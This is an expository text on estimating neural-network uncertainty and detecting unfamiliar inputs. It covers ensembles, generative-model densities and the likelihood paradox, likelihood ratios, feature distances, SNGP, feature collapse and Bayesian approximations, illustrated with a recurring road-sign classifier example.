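An ensemble of five networks uses five times as much computation as one of its members, so it might be fair to compare it with a larger single network. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues made this comparison in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) and found that a larger network with similar accuracy could match the ensemble's uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar images and its robustness to changes in the data. Differences between the ensemble's members did not meaningfully improve those estimates. How well an ensemble did on shifted data depended mostly on how well it did on familiar data.

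This weakens the early evidence for ensembles, because some of their advantage under corruption may have come from being better classifiers. Disagreement can still be useful. The car networks output a pressure with no confidence, so only disagreement between members gave a warning about the estates. But developers of a classifier who have the resources for either option have less reason to choose the ensemble than the 2019 results suggested.

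Disagreement within an ensemble may also shrink as its member networks get larger. Andreas Kirsch reported this in 2025 for models ranging from small networks to modern image classifiers. He proposed that it happens because a large network already behaves like an average of many smaller ones.

Suppose that small networks are equally likely to give a night sign a 0.9 or a 0.1 probability of being a 30. A large ensemble of them has a total entropy of 1 bit, of which 0.53 bits are disagreement. If each member is instead an average of 100 such networks, nearly all the members give between 0.4 and 0.6, and the disagreement falls to about 0.005 bits. The total is still 1 bit, but almost all of it now counts as chance, even though there is no new information about the sign. Kirsch recovered some of the lost disagreement by splitting large networks into different smaller ones.

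Young found the same effect from longer training. He used a noisy version of his case with two inputs, in which the label at the second input matches the hidden bit 90% of the time. The true epistemic uncertainty is 0.53 bits. Eight networks trained on many simulated problems. Each problem had its own hidden bit, so the best prediction for the second input was 50%. As the networks learned this, their disagreement fell from 0.33 bits to 0.0005 bits. A calibration test would not have revealed this underestimate, because 50% is the correct frequency over all the simulated problems. The total entropy remained high in this case, so a developer who checked it instead of the disagreement would still have seen a warning.

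### Cheaper ensembles

Many researchers have tried to get the benefits of an ensemble without training several full networks, but members that share most of their weights also tend to make the same mistakes.

In BatchEnsemble, all members share one large table of weights, and each adjusts it with its own small set of multipliers, so they can run together in a single pass. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) shows that these members can reach only a small part of the solutions available to separately trained networks. In its experiments, BatchEnsemble did worse than both deep ensembles and dropout sampling.

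A last-layer ensemble saves even more, since its members share everything except the final layer. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (Gillis, Spadon and colleagues, 2026) examines why these members often become nearly identical. One remedy is to penalise members for having similar weights. On a small image classifier, this raised weight diversity from 0.04 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the AUROC for detecting new kinds of object rose only from 0.646 to 0.656, because members with very different weights can still make nearly the same predictions.

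Gillis, Spadon and colleagues instead penalised similarity between the values the members compute for each image. The variance of the members' predictions on familiar images rose from 0.00005 to 0.0093, compared with 0.022 for a full deep ensemble. With two stronger networks, detection of very different images improved from 0.892 to 0.912 and from 0.922 to 0.946. However, changing the last step cannot help if the shared part of the network computes the same values for a night sign and a daytime sign.

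*Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) builds an ensemble from one trained network. It randomly changes the weights of a hidden layer, then adjusts the next layer to keep that layer's output on a set of training images as close as possible to the original. Each repetition produces another member of the ensemble. The adjustment makes the members agree on images like those in the training set, but they may differ on other images. In the stop-sign example, this would mean randomly changing the glare weight and correcting any resulting changes in the daytime answers.

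On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, this method matched or slightly beat a deep ensemble of five at detecting unfamiliar images. Its AUROC was 0.916 against the deep ensemble's 0.911 for images similar to those in CIFAR-10, and 0.951 against 0.946 for very different ones. The deep ensemble was more accurate on familiar images (96.6% against 95.6%). Training the original network took 8,010 seconds, and making the ensemble from it took at most about 100 more. Training fifty separate networks would have taken roughly 400,000 seconds. The method doesn't reduce the computation needed to run the finished ensemble, because every member still has to process each image.

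Quint also applied the method to networks that predict the movements of simulated robots. The AUROC for recognising unfamiliar movements was 0.998 for a four-legged robot but 0.343 for a humanoid one, so the humanoid's ensemble was usually less uncertain about unfamiliar movements than about familiar ones. She notes that a change in the inputs does not necessarily increase disagreement within the ensemble, even though the method is designed to produce disagreement.

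### When all the networks are wrong together

The error of each network at an input x has two parts:

error of member k = shared error(x) + individual error of member k(x).

Disagreement between ensemble members measures the spread of their individual errors, but not the error they all share. Tangsali and colleagues estimate that with five members, the measured spread is typically off by about 35%. Adding members would make that measurement more precise but would not change the shared error.

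Members of an ensemble are likely to share errors because they usually have the same design and training data. Suppose every 30 sign in the town stands on a yellow pole and no other sign does. A yellow pole is easier to recognise than a digit, so all five networks may learn to detect the pole. If they do, and the mountain pass has a 50 sign on a yellow pole, all five will answer "30" with high confidence. Training more networks on the same photographs would probably produce more that detect the pole. A network trained on photographs from another town might give a different answer, which is a reason to prefer Salay and colleagues' suggestion of a second recogniser with a different model and different data.

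Lakshminarayanan and colleagues saw a mild case of this in their experiment with letters, where the digit networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. The car networks may be a more serious case. On estates, the ensemble's prediction of total air resistance was off by 9.9% on average, compared with 9.7% for its first member alone. Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions, so the lack of improvement suggests that the five networks were mostly wrong in the same direction.

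ReLU networks also tend to agree because each one continues in a straight line far enough from the training data. Suppose several networks learn the curve 1/r² from examples with r up to 1, where the curve has a height of 1 and a slope of −2. If every network continues in a straight line from there, they all predict about −1 at r = 2, where the correct value is 0.25. Their predictions differ little because they all fitted the same slope at the edge of the data.

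*Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports an experiment with this curve. An ordinary ensemble had an error of 2.42 at distances outside the training range, and the ratio of its disagreement to its error was only 0.09. A second ensemble computed the distance r exactly from a point's coordinates, so it only had to learn how the value depends on r. Its error stayed at about 0.05 for points in new directions but at familiar distances. At new distances its error was 4.88, about twice that of the ordinary ensemble, and its disagreement was still not a reliable warning. Someone who knew the design could have predicted where it would fail, because the networks compute the distance exactly but have to extrapolate the curve.

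## Can the density of the training data show where a model is unreliable?

If all the networks in an ensemble make the same mistake, they agree, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal it. A density estimate uses the training data instead of the networks' answers. If few training photographs resembled x, the classifier had few examples of such inputs to learn from, and there is less reason to trust its answer. In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed fitting a density function p(x) to the training inputs and rejecting any new input for which p(x) falls below a threshold.

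This would suit the road-sign developers. They have no night photographs, but a density fitted to their daytime photographs should be low for night ones, and fitting it requires no labels. They could fit it to the pixels or to the classifier's features, which are the values its last hidden layer computes from the pixels.

### Densities over pixels

A generative model is a network that learns to produce new examples like its training data, and several kinds also give a density for any picture. A normalising flow, for instance, turns a picture x into a list of numbers f(x) through reversible steps. Training adjusts the steps until the lists for the training pictures look like draws from a standard Gaussian, which is a bell curve in as many dimensions as the picture has pixel values. The density of a picture is then

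p(x) = (Gaussian density at f(x)) × (factor by which f stretches volume near x).

The second factor is necessary because a density is a probability per unit of volume, so it changes when the volume does.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on pictures of house numbers. They trained another flow on pictures of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits. They measured likelihood, the density a model assigns to data, in bits per dimension. This is the negative logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

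| Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (digits) |

Both flows gave the unfamiliar images the higher likelihood. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits. The density of a typical house-number image was therefore about 10^994 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image.

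Nearly the whole range of likelihoods was higher for house numbers, so a few odd pictures did not cause this. Two other types of generative model had the same problem, and averaging five flows hardly changed the result. Yet a flow trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 pictures a lower likelihood. Pictures of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 flow. A mostly black night photograph resembles such a picture more than a photograph of a daytime street does, so the road-sign developers' density might well be higher for night photographs than for their own training photographs.

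### Why unfamiliar pictures can have a high density

Nalisnick and colleagues found that the two collections have similar average pixel values, but that house numbers vary less around them. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, show with a single number t why this matters. Suppose a model has learned perfectly that familiar inputs follow a standard Gaussian, so that

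log p(t) = constant − t²/2.

If unfamiliar inputs have the same average but a spread of only 0.1, their average t² is 0.01 instead of 1. Their log density is then higher by (1 − 0.01)/2 = 0.495 on average, even though the model is correct. Nalisnick and colleagues confirmed the effect by showing that making real pictures greyer raised their likelihood. For a simplified flow, they derived an approximation in which house numbers get a higher likelihood than the training pictures whatever weights training produces, which would explain why averaging five flows did not help.

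With many dimensions, such small differences add up. In a standard Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions, the log density at a distance r from the centre is a constant minus r²/2. For a typical sample r² is about 1,000, so the log density is about 500 nats (units of the natural logarithm) higher at the centre, which makes the density about 10^217 times higher. Yet samples almost never fall near the centre, and nearly all of them lie at a distance between 29 and 34. The volume within a distance r grows as r^1000, so the dense region in the middle has too little volume to contain more than a tiny fraction of them. Zhang and Wischik point out that low density is not the same as a lack of samples.

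Density also depends on the scale used to measure the inputs. Suppose that 20% of the training photographs have a brightness between 1 and 10, and 80% have a brightness between 10 and 100. On this scale, the average density is higher in the lower range, because the upper range has four times as many photographs but is ten times as wide. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, both ranges have length 1, so the average density is higher in the upper range.

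| Brightness | Share of photographs | Average density, original scale | Average density, logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 20% | 2.2% per unit | 20% per unit |
| 10 to 100 | 80% | 0.9% per unit | 80% per unit |

The same dim photographs lie in the densest region on the original scale and in the sparsest region on the logarithmic scale.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, proved that this freedom has almost no limit. For any continuous score of the inputs that stays above some positive number, a reversible change of coordinates can make the density of every input equal its score, and it only has to alter one coordinate. A change of coordinates can also swap the densities of two chosen inputs while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

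They illustrate the problem with a picture of black pixels in many slightly different shades, with about one white pixel in a thousand. A person would pick out the white pixels as unusual. But these all have nearly the same colour, while the black ones are spread over a thousand times as much colour space, so the two groups have equal density. A rule based on density would flag only a particular dark grey.

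Pixel values depend on how camera makers design their sensors to respond to light, which they do without density estimation in mind. The theorems apply to continuous inputs, whereas digital pictures are discrete. Using the probabilities of whole groups of pictures avoids the problem, because those probabilities do not depend on coordinates. But the answer then depends on how the groups are chosen, as it did for Pal and colleagues' blind-spot mass.

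Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath instead attributed the problem to imperfect models, arguing in 2021 that if two collections of pictures never overlap, a perfect model of one would give the other a density of zero. Le Lan and Dinh doubt the premise, since adding even slight random noise to the pictures would make the collections overlap. Better generative models should eventually solve the problem if the 2021 argument is right, but if Le Lan and Dinh are right, even a perfect model would need further assumptions about which inputs count as unusual.

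### Typicality tests

If familiar pictures have a characteristic density, a density far above it is suspicious too. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore flag a batch of new pictures when

| average of −log p(x) over the batch − average of −log p(x) over the training data | > ε.

They set ε using familiar pictures held out from training, so that about 1% of familiar batches cause a false alarm. In the Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions, the log density of samples has a standard deviation of about 22 nats, so the centre, whose log density is 500 nats above the samples' average, would stand out clearly.

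With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number pictures and all batches of ten. Single pictures are harder to judge, but a car approaching a sign needs a result from one photograph. The test also fails when familiar and unfamiliar pictures have the same range of likelihoods. For a flow trained on celebrity faces, the likelihoods of faces and of CIFAR-10 pictures peaked at nearly the same value, and no threshold could separate them. Changing coordinates can also make the test fail, because the test uses only the density.

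### Likelihood ratios

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, looked at which pixels produced the high likelihoods. For a model trained on clothing, it was mostly the black background. The more black pixels a picture had, the higher its likelihood, with a correlation of 0.85, and handwritten digits have a lot of black around them. Their remedy compares two models:

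score = log p(x) − log p_background(x).

The background model has the same design but is trained on pictures in which some pixel values, usually 10% to 20%, have been randomly replaced. This destroys shapes but preserves general properties, such as how much of a picture is black, so the subtraction should remove the influence of those properties.

Replacing the plain likelihood with the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.095, far worse than guessing, to 0.931 for house numbers, and from 0.089 to 0.994 for digits. Ren and colleagues also trained a model on DNA from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested it on classes discovered after 2016. There the ratio raised the AUROC only from 0.626 to 0.755, and this may be the more realistic test, because new bacteria resemble known ones. They had also tuned the method on other unfamiliar data, such as bacteria discovered between 2011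 and 2016, and the road-sign developers may have no comparable data for tuning.

Zhang and Wischik argue that the ratio is more than a patch. By a theorem of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, if unfamiliar inputs have a known density p_out, no test catches more of them at a given false alarm rate than one based on the ratio p_out(x)/p(x). The ratio also gives a probability:

P(x is unfamiliar) = 1 / (1 + (1 − a)/(a × ratio)),

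where a is the share of unfamiliar inputs in use. If a fifth of photographs are taken at night, and a certain photograph has ten times the density under a model of night as under a model of day, it is a night photograph with a probability of 1/(1 + 0.8/2) = 71%. Le Lan and Dinh add that a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio.

But p_out has to be specified, and fitting it to night photographs requires already having night photographs. Ren and colleagues use scrambled training pictures as a stand-in, and other researchers have used large general collections of pictures or a file compressor. Bishop's original rule is also a likelihood ratio, with a constant as p_out. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that plain density is the best possible detector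 if unfamiliar inputs are uniformly distributed. Nearly all possible pictures are noise, so assuming a uniform distribution means assuming that most unfamiliar pictures from the camera will be noise.

### Recent generative models

Results in *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) fit this reading. For a modern flow trained on CIFAR-10, plain likelihood detected several kinds of added noise almost perfectly (AUROC 1.00) but still failed to detect images of house numbers (AUROC 0.105).

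Their own method ignores the density and examines the list of numbers f(x). For a familiar picture, these 3,072 numbers should look like independent draws from a bell curve, and one picture provides enough of them to check. One statistic tests whether the numbers have the right overall distribution, and another tests for repeating patterns, which independent numbers would not have. The score is the more extreme of the two.

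| Test images | Likelihood | Typicality | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 with altered contrast | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

The figures are AUROCs for single pictures. The new method would probably help the road-sign developers notice snow, but would help much less with fog. A known defect is that it flags large areas of constant colour even in familiar pictures, so it might flag a black night scene but also an ordinary sign against a plain sky. The method's success also depends on how this type of flow happens to arrange pictures, because a change of coordinates can swap a usual and an unusual input without altering the Gaussian.

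Bomatter and colleagues also show that such results can depend on how the images are resized. An earlier detector had separated CIFAR-10 from celebrity faces with an AUROC of 0.999 when its developers enlarged the CIFAR-10 pictures to match the size of the faces. Shrinking the faces instead lowered the AUROC to 0.502, so the detector was apparently detecting blur.

Other recent papers disagree about how well likelihood-based detection can be repaired. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) reports that raising the entropy of unfamiliar inputs restored the expected order of likelihoods in ten pairs of datasets. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) argues that most repairs still reduce a picture to one or a few numbers and ignore the rest of what the model has learned. Its own method works on batches of inputs,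 though, so it would not help with a single sign.

### Distances between features

A classifier's features should be a better place to measure familiarity, because they reflect shapes and symbols more than background. In 2018 Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed fitting one Gaussian to the features of each class. Each class c has its own average μ_c, and all classes share one covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of an input from class c is

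d_c(x) = √[(h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)],

where h(x) is the list of features. The smallest d_c(x) over all classes serves as the uncertainty. This is a density estimate too, because the log density of each Gaussian is a constant minus half the squared distance.

Suppose the only features are redness and brightness, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so redder signs are usually brighter. If a sign differs from its class average by a in redness and b in brightness, the formula becomes

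d² = (a² − 2 × 0.8 × a × b + b²) / (1 − 0.8²).

| Sign | a | b | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much redder and brighter | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Slightly redder but darker | 1 | −1 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

The dark red sign is closer to the average by ordinary distance, but it is stranger because it breaks the usual pattern.

Results vary a great deal. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, the Mahalanobis distance separated digits from clothing with an AUROC of 0.942, but new bacteria from known ones with only 0.525, hardly better than guessing. Scaling distances by the spread of the data does not always help. In one test in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), the fitted Gaussians described familiar data well, yet detection improved steadily as the researchers replaced the fitted covariance with one that treats all features alike.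 This change turned the Mahalanobis distance into ordinary Euclidean distance and made the density model worse.

### Distance awareness

The methods so far add a detector to a finished classifier. Liu and colleagues instead wanted a classifier whose own probabilities become cautious far from the training data. They describe uncertainty estimation as a game in which nature may choose the worst possible labels for inputs outside the training domain. The best strategy, under the Brier score and many similar measures, is

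prediction = P(x is inside) × (what the model has learned) + P(x is outside) × (equal probability for every label).

Suppose the classifier distinguishes 40 types of sign and gives one photograph a 95% probability of "stop", but the photograph has only a 10% chance of being inside the training domain. The best prediction for "stop" is then 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 2.5% ≈ 12%.

To show where it is unreliable, a classifier has to be distance aware, meaning its uncertainty u(x) rises with the distance between x and the training data. Ordinary softmax confidence instead depends on how far x is from the boundaries between classes.

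Liu and colleagues' method, called SNGP (for "spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process"), makes two changes to a standard network. It replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a Bayesian model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training features. It also limits how far the hidden layers can distort distances, so that the features of two different pictures stay apart. Formally, the features h must satisfy

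L_1 × distance(x, x′) ≤ distance(h(x), h(x′)) ≤ L_2 × distance(x, x′)

for two positive constants L_1 and L_2. This is a bi-Lipschitz condition.

The limit works in residual networks, where each layer adds a correction g(x) to its input x instead of replacing it. Spectral normalisation scales down a layer's weights so that the corrections for two inputs x and x′ differ by at most c times the distance between the inputs, with c below 1. The outputs x + g(x) and x′ + g(x′) are then between 1 − c and 1 + c times as far apart as the inputs. But these bounds multiply from layer to layer. With c = 0.5 and ten layers, they allow anything from 0.001 to 58 times the original distance, so the guarantee for a deep network is weak.

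Liu and colleagues tested SNGP on small images and on requests to a chatbot. They found it competitive with deep ensembles at calibration and at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and it needs only one network and one forward pass.

### Feature collapse

Without such a limit, a classifier can ignore anything that does not help with its training task. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) describes the resulting feature collapse, in which the network gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones. If the road-sign classifier has learned to recognise 30 signs by their yellow poles, a 50 sign on a yellow pole can have exactly the features of a 30. The 50 sign's Mahalanobis distance is then small, so it does not show that the prediction is unreliable.

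Test accuracy does not reveal the problem either. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) trained two small networks on two interlocking crescents of points. Both reached about 99% accuracy, but only one had collapsed features. On similar data, *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) attached a Gaussian process to an unconstrained network and found that the predictions were certain even far from the training points. With a constrained network, uncertainty increased away from the points, as it should.

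Jishnu Mukhoti and colleagues combined the constraint with feature densities in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021). Their method works as follows:

1. Train a residual network with spectral normalisation and an ordinary softmax output.
2. Fit a Gaussian to the features of each class, each with its own covariance matrix.
3. For a new input, read a low total density under these Gaussians as epistemic uncertainty.
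4. If the density is high, read the softmax entropy as aleatoric uncertainty.

This separates the half-hidden speed-limit sign from the night sign more clearly than entropy alone. The half-hidden sign should have familiar features and high entropy, while the night sign should have unfamiliar features, whatever its entropy. In experiments by Mukhoti and colleagues, the constraint was enough for feature density to capture epistemic uncertainty reliably. An earlier density method that did not address feature collapse reached an AUROC of only 0.74 when distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 images.

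Researchers still understand feature collapse poorly. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) presents a method that avoids it in experiments without requiring a residual network, but acknowledges that a deep theoretical explanation is missing. Methods that work on images may also fail on other kinds of data. In *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs*, Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors on brain signals from people imagining movements, leaving one type of movement out of the training data each time. Dropout sampling did best, ahead of Mukhoti and colleagues' method and two based on distance. Brain signals are so noisy that, for many participants, familiar movements could have higher uncertainty than the unfamiliar one.

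### Familiar inputs and correct answers

Even a perfect measure of familiarity would not measure correctness, because a classifier can be wrong about common inputs and right about rare ones. If half-hidden signs filled the training set, they would have a high density, and the classifier would still get half of them wrong. Mishra and Lone's daytime models read most night signs correctly, so a detector that rejected every night photograph would mostly reject correct answers. Liu and colleagues' worst-case strategy has the same drawback, because it spreads the probability evenly over all labels even where the classifier usually generalizes correctly.

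To get from density to u(x), someone has to find out how often the classifier is wrong at each level of density. Ramalho and Miranda (2019), in *Density estimation in representation space to predict model uncertainty*, trained a second network to do this for a classifier of ImageNet pictures:

1. Store the features of all 1.2 million training pictures, which take up 5 gigabytes.
2. For each picture, find the ten other training pictures with the most similar features.
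3. Give the second network those neighbours' features, whether each neighbour's label matches the classifier's answer, and the softmax confidence.
4. Train it to predict whether the classifier's answer is wrong.

The training needs some pictures that the classifier gets wrong, but no unfamiliar pictures. Ramalho and Miranda used the classifier's remaining errors on its own training set. They then measured how well several scores detected errors on new pictures of familiar kinds, and how well they detected pictures of kinds outside the classifier's 1,000 labels.

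| Score | Errors on familiar kinds | Unknown kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.844 | 0.818 |
| Average distance to neighbours | 0.772 | 0.816 |
| Neighbours that share the predicted label | 0.818 | 0.822 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.786 | 0.835 |
| Second network | 0.862 | 0.846 |

The figures are AUROCs. Distances were clearly worse than softmax confidence at finding errors, though the Mahalanobis distance was slightly better at finding pictures of unknown kinds. Ramalho and Miranda suggest that many wrongly classified pictures lie close to the training data, where the classifier cannot separate two kinds. The neighbours' labels help there, because a picture's classification is doubtful if its neighbours are a mixture of huskies and wolves, even when they are very near. The second network did best at both tasks, but its lead over softmax confidence was small.

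The second network's output is at least the right kind of quantity, the chance that the answer to a particular picture is wrong. But a good AUROC does not show that the predicted chances are right, and they may well be too low, since classifiers usually make fewer errors on their training pictures than on new ones. For the road signs, the second network would learn from daytime photographs how the chance of error rises with distance from the neighbours. It can only apply the same relation to a night sign, and the developers have no labelled night photographs to check whether darkness causes more errors than an equally large difference between two daytime photographs.

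## What do Bayesian methods say about inputs unlike any seen?

Bayesian methods can give an uncertainty for a sign photographed at night even if none of the training photographs were taken at night. Training turns a prior over candidate models into a posterior, but it changes the relative probability of two models only if they make different predictions about the training photographs. Two models that agree by day and disagree at night therefore keep the relative probability they had in the prior, so the uncertainty at night comes mostly from the prior.

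### Averaging over candidate models

For a neural network, a candidate model is one setting w of all the network's weights. Bayes' rule gives its probability after training on the data D:

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) × p(w).

Here p(w) is the prior, p(D | w) is the probability that this network assigns to the training labels, and p(w | D) is the posterior. The prediction for a new input x is the posterior predictive distribution,

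p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

This is an average of the predictions of all possible networks, in which each network counts in proportion to its posterior probability.

Suppose there are only three candidate networks, with equal prior probabilities. For a sign photographed at night, they give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that it is a 30. The first two fit the daytime labels equally well, and the third makes those labels only a tenth as probable. The posterior probabilities are then 47.6%, 47.6% and 4.8%, and the average prediction is 67%. If the developers had instead given the first network a prior probability of 60% and the others 20% each, the average prediction from the same photographs would have been 78%. More daytime photographs could rule out the third network, but they could not distinguish between the first two as long as those agree by day.

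### A Gaussian process with one observation

With a Gaussian process, one can calculate the posterior exactly. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions, under which the function's values at any finite list of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A formula called the kernel gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / (2l²)),

where the length scale l is roughly the distance over which the function's values stay similar. Before any observation, the function has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 at every input.

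Suppose that l = 1 and someone observes the value at x = 0 exactly. The variance at any other x is then

1 − k(x, 0)² = 1 − exp(−x²),

which is 0.22 at x = 0.5, 0.63 at x = 1 and 0.9999 at x = 3. The predicted value also returns to the prior. If the observed value was 2, the prediction is 1.76 at x = 0.5 and 1.21 at x = 1, but only 0.02 at x = 3. So far away, the observation has almost no influence, and the answer is simply the mean and variance assumed at the start.

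Many people expect a Bayesian method to behave this way. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, explain that with this kernel the variance is a constant minus a sum that resembles a density estimate, so the variance is high wherever training inputs are rare. They expect the resemblance to break down for inputs with many dimensions. Other kernels behave differently. The table shows the variance after the same single observation under three priors, the third of which assumes that the function repeats every 3 units.

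| x | Length scale 1 | Length scale 3 | Repeats every 3 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.63 | 0 |

At x = 3 the variance is almost 1, 0.63 or 0, and the observation gives no reason to prefer any of these. With more data, one could estimate the length scale or check for repetition, but only within the range of the data. Using the result beyond that range means assuming that the pattern continues.

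Such an assumption can be worth making. D'Angelo and Henning generated data with a repeating pattern and found that a repeating kernel halved the ordinary kernel's squared error on test data, from 0.029 to 0.014. But the repeating kernel's uncertainty no longer depended on where the training data lay, so it was useless for detecting unfamiliar inputs. They see this as a general trade-off, because prior knowledge that helps a model generalise also makes it more certain about inputs it has not seen.

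They also give an extreme example with only two candidate functions, which differ at every input. A little data rules one out, and the uncertainty then disappears everywhere, including far from the data, even though the inference is correct. For a Bayesian method, uncertainty over the whole input space therefore depends largely on the assumption about which functions are possible.

### Four approximations for neural networks

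Nobody can exactly calculate the average over all settings of a network with millions of weights, so researchers approximate it. The tutorial *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) distinguishes methods that approximate it by optimisation from those that use sampling.

The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network. It measures how steeply the training loss rises around the final weights, and fits a Gaussian that is narrow in steep directions and wide in flat ones. The prediction is an average over networks drawn from this Gaussian, or a formula that approximates that average. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) reports timings for a classifier of CIFAR-10 images. Fitting the Gaussian for the last layer alone took 23 seconds, and predictions for the test set then took 1.7 seconds instead of 1.2. Covering all the layers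 took 78 seconds to fit and 151 seconds to predict. The last-layer version needs little enough computation for very large networks, but as Gillis and Trappenberg note, it ignores any uncertainty about the features that the earlier layers compute.

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight. Each weight then has a mean and a spread, which doubles the number of values to learn. Training adjusts these values to bring the approximation as close as possible to the true posterior, and the prediction is an average over sampled weights. The posterior of a large network has many separate peaks, and the approximation usually covers only one, so it tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty.

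Dropout sampling also counts as a kind of variational inference if developers switch units off during both training and use. It needs no extra training, but each run takes as much computation as an ordinary prediction. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that the share of units switched off controls both how the network learns and how much uncertainty the method estimates, so it is hard to adjust for one purpose without affecting the other.

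Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is the most faithful of the four and by far the most expensive:

1. Start from some setting of the weights and give it a random push, like a particle on a landscape where more probable settings lie lower.
2. Simulate the particle's motion in many small steps, using the whole training set to calculate the slope at each step.
3. Accept the end point as a new sample or stay at the old one, according to a rule that corrects for errors in the simulation.
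4. Repeat many times, discard the early samples, and average the predictions of the rest.

If Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs for long enough, its samples follow the true posterior. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran it for a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, with 70,248 steps for every sample. The 720 samples they kept required as much computation as 60 million passes through the training set. They wanted to learn how a true posterior behaves, not to offer a practical method. They found that a deep ensemble's predictions were closer to the average over the true posterior than those of standard variational inference, which supports the view of ensembles as approximately Bayesian.

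### A limit on confidence far from the data

An ordinary ReLU network becomes completely confident far from its training data. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that a Gaussian distribution over the weights prevents this for classifiers with two classes, even if only the last layer has one. Their proof uses a standard approximation for the average prediction,

confidence ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−gap / √(1 + πv/8))),

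where "gap" is the average score gap between the two classes and v is its variance. Far from the data, the average gap grows in proportion to the distance. The standard deviation √v does too, because an error in a weight matters more when the input it multiplies is larger. The ratio of the two therefore settles at a fixed value, and the confidence settles below 100%.

The classifier that tells red stop signs from blue parking signs had a score gap of 2 × redness. Suppose that, instead of being fixed at 2, the coefficient follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 2.

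| Redness | Weight exactly 2 | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 87% | 72% |
| 5 | 99.995% | 99.5% | 74% |
| 10 | over 99.9999% | 99.8% | 74% |
| Limit | 100% | 99.8% | 74% |

The limit is below 100% in both of the last two columns, but 99.8% is still very confident. A wider Gaussian lowers the limit, but it also makes the classifier less confident about an ordinary stop sign with a redness of 1. Kristiadi and colleagues mention this trade-off as a reason not to make the prior as wide as possible. More training photographs of ordinary signs would narrow the Gaussian for the redness weight, which would raise the limit towards 100%.

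In their experiments, the last-layer method lowered average confidence on extremely bright random noise from 98.9% to 50.6% for a classifier of two CIFAR-10 classes. They had chosen the width of the prior partly to give low confidence on random noise, so this drop is less impressive than it sounds. For a classifier of all ten CIFAR-10 classes, average confidence on images of house numbers fell from 62.5% to 45.9%, but the AUROC for detecting them rose only from 0.958 to 0.964. The theorem covers only two classes, and for a classifier of ten handwritten digits, the last-layer method still gave 99.9% confidence on bright noise.

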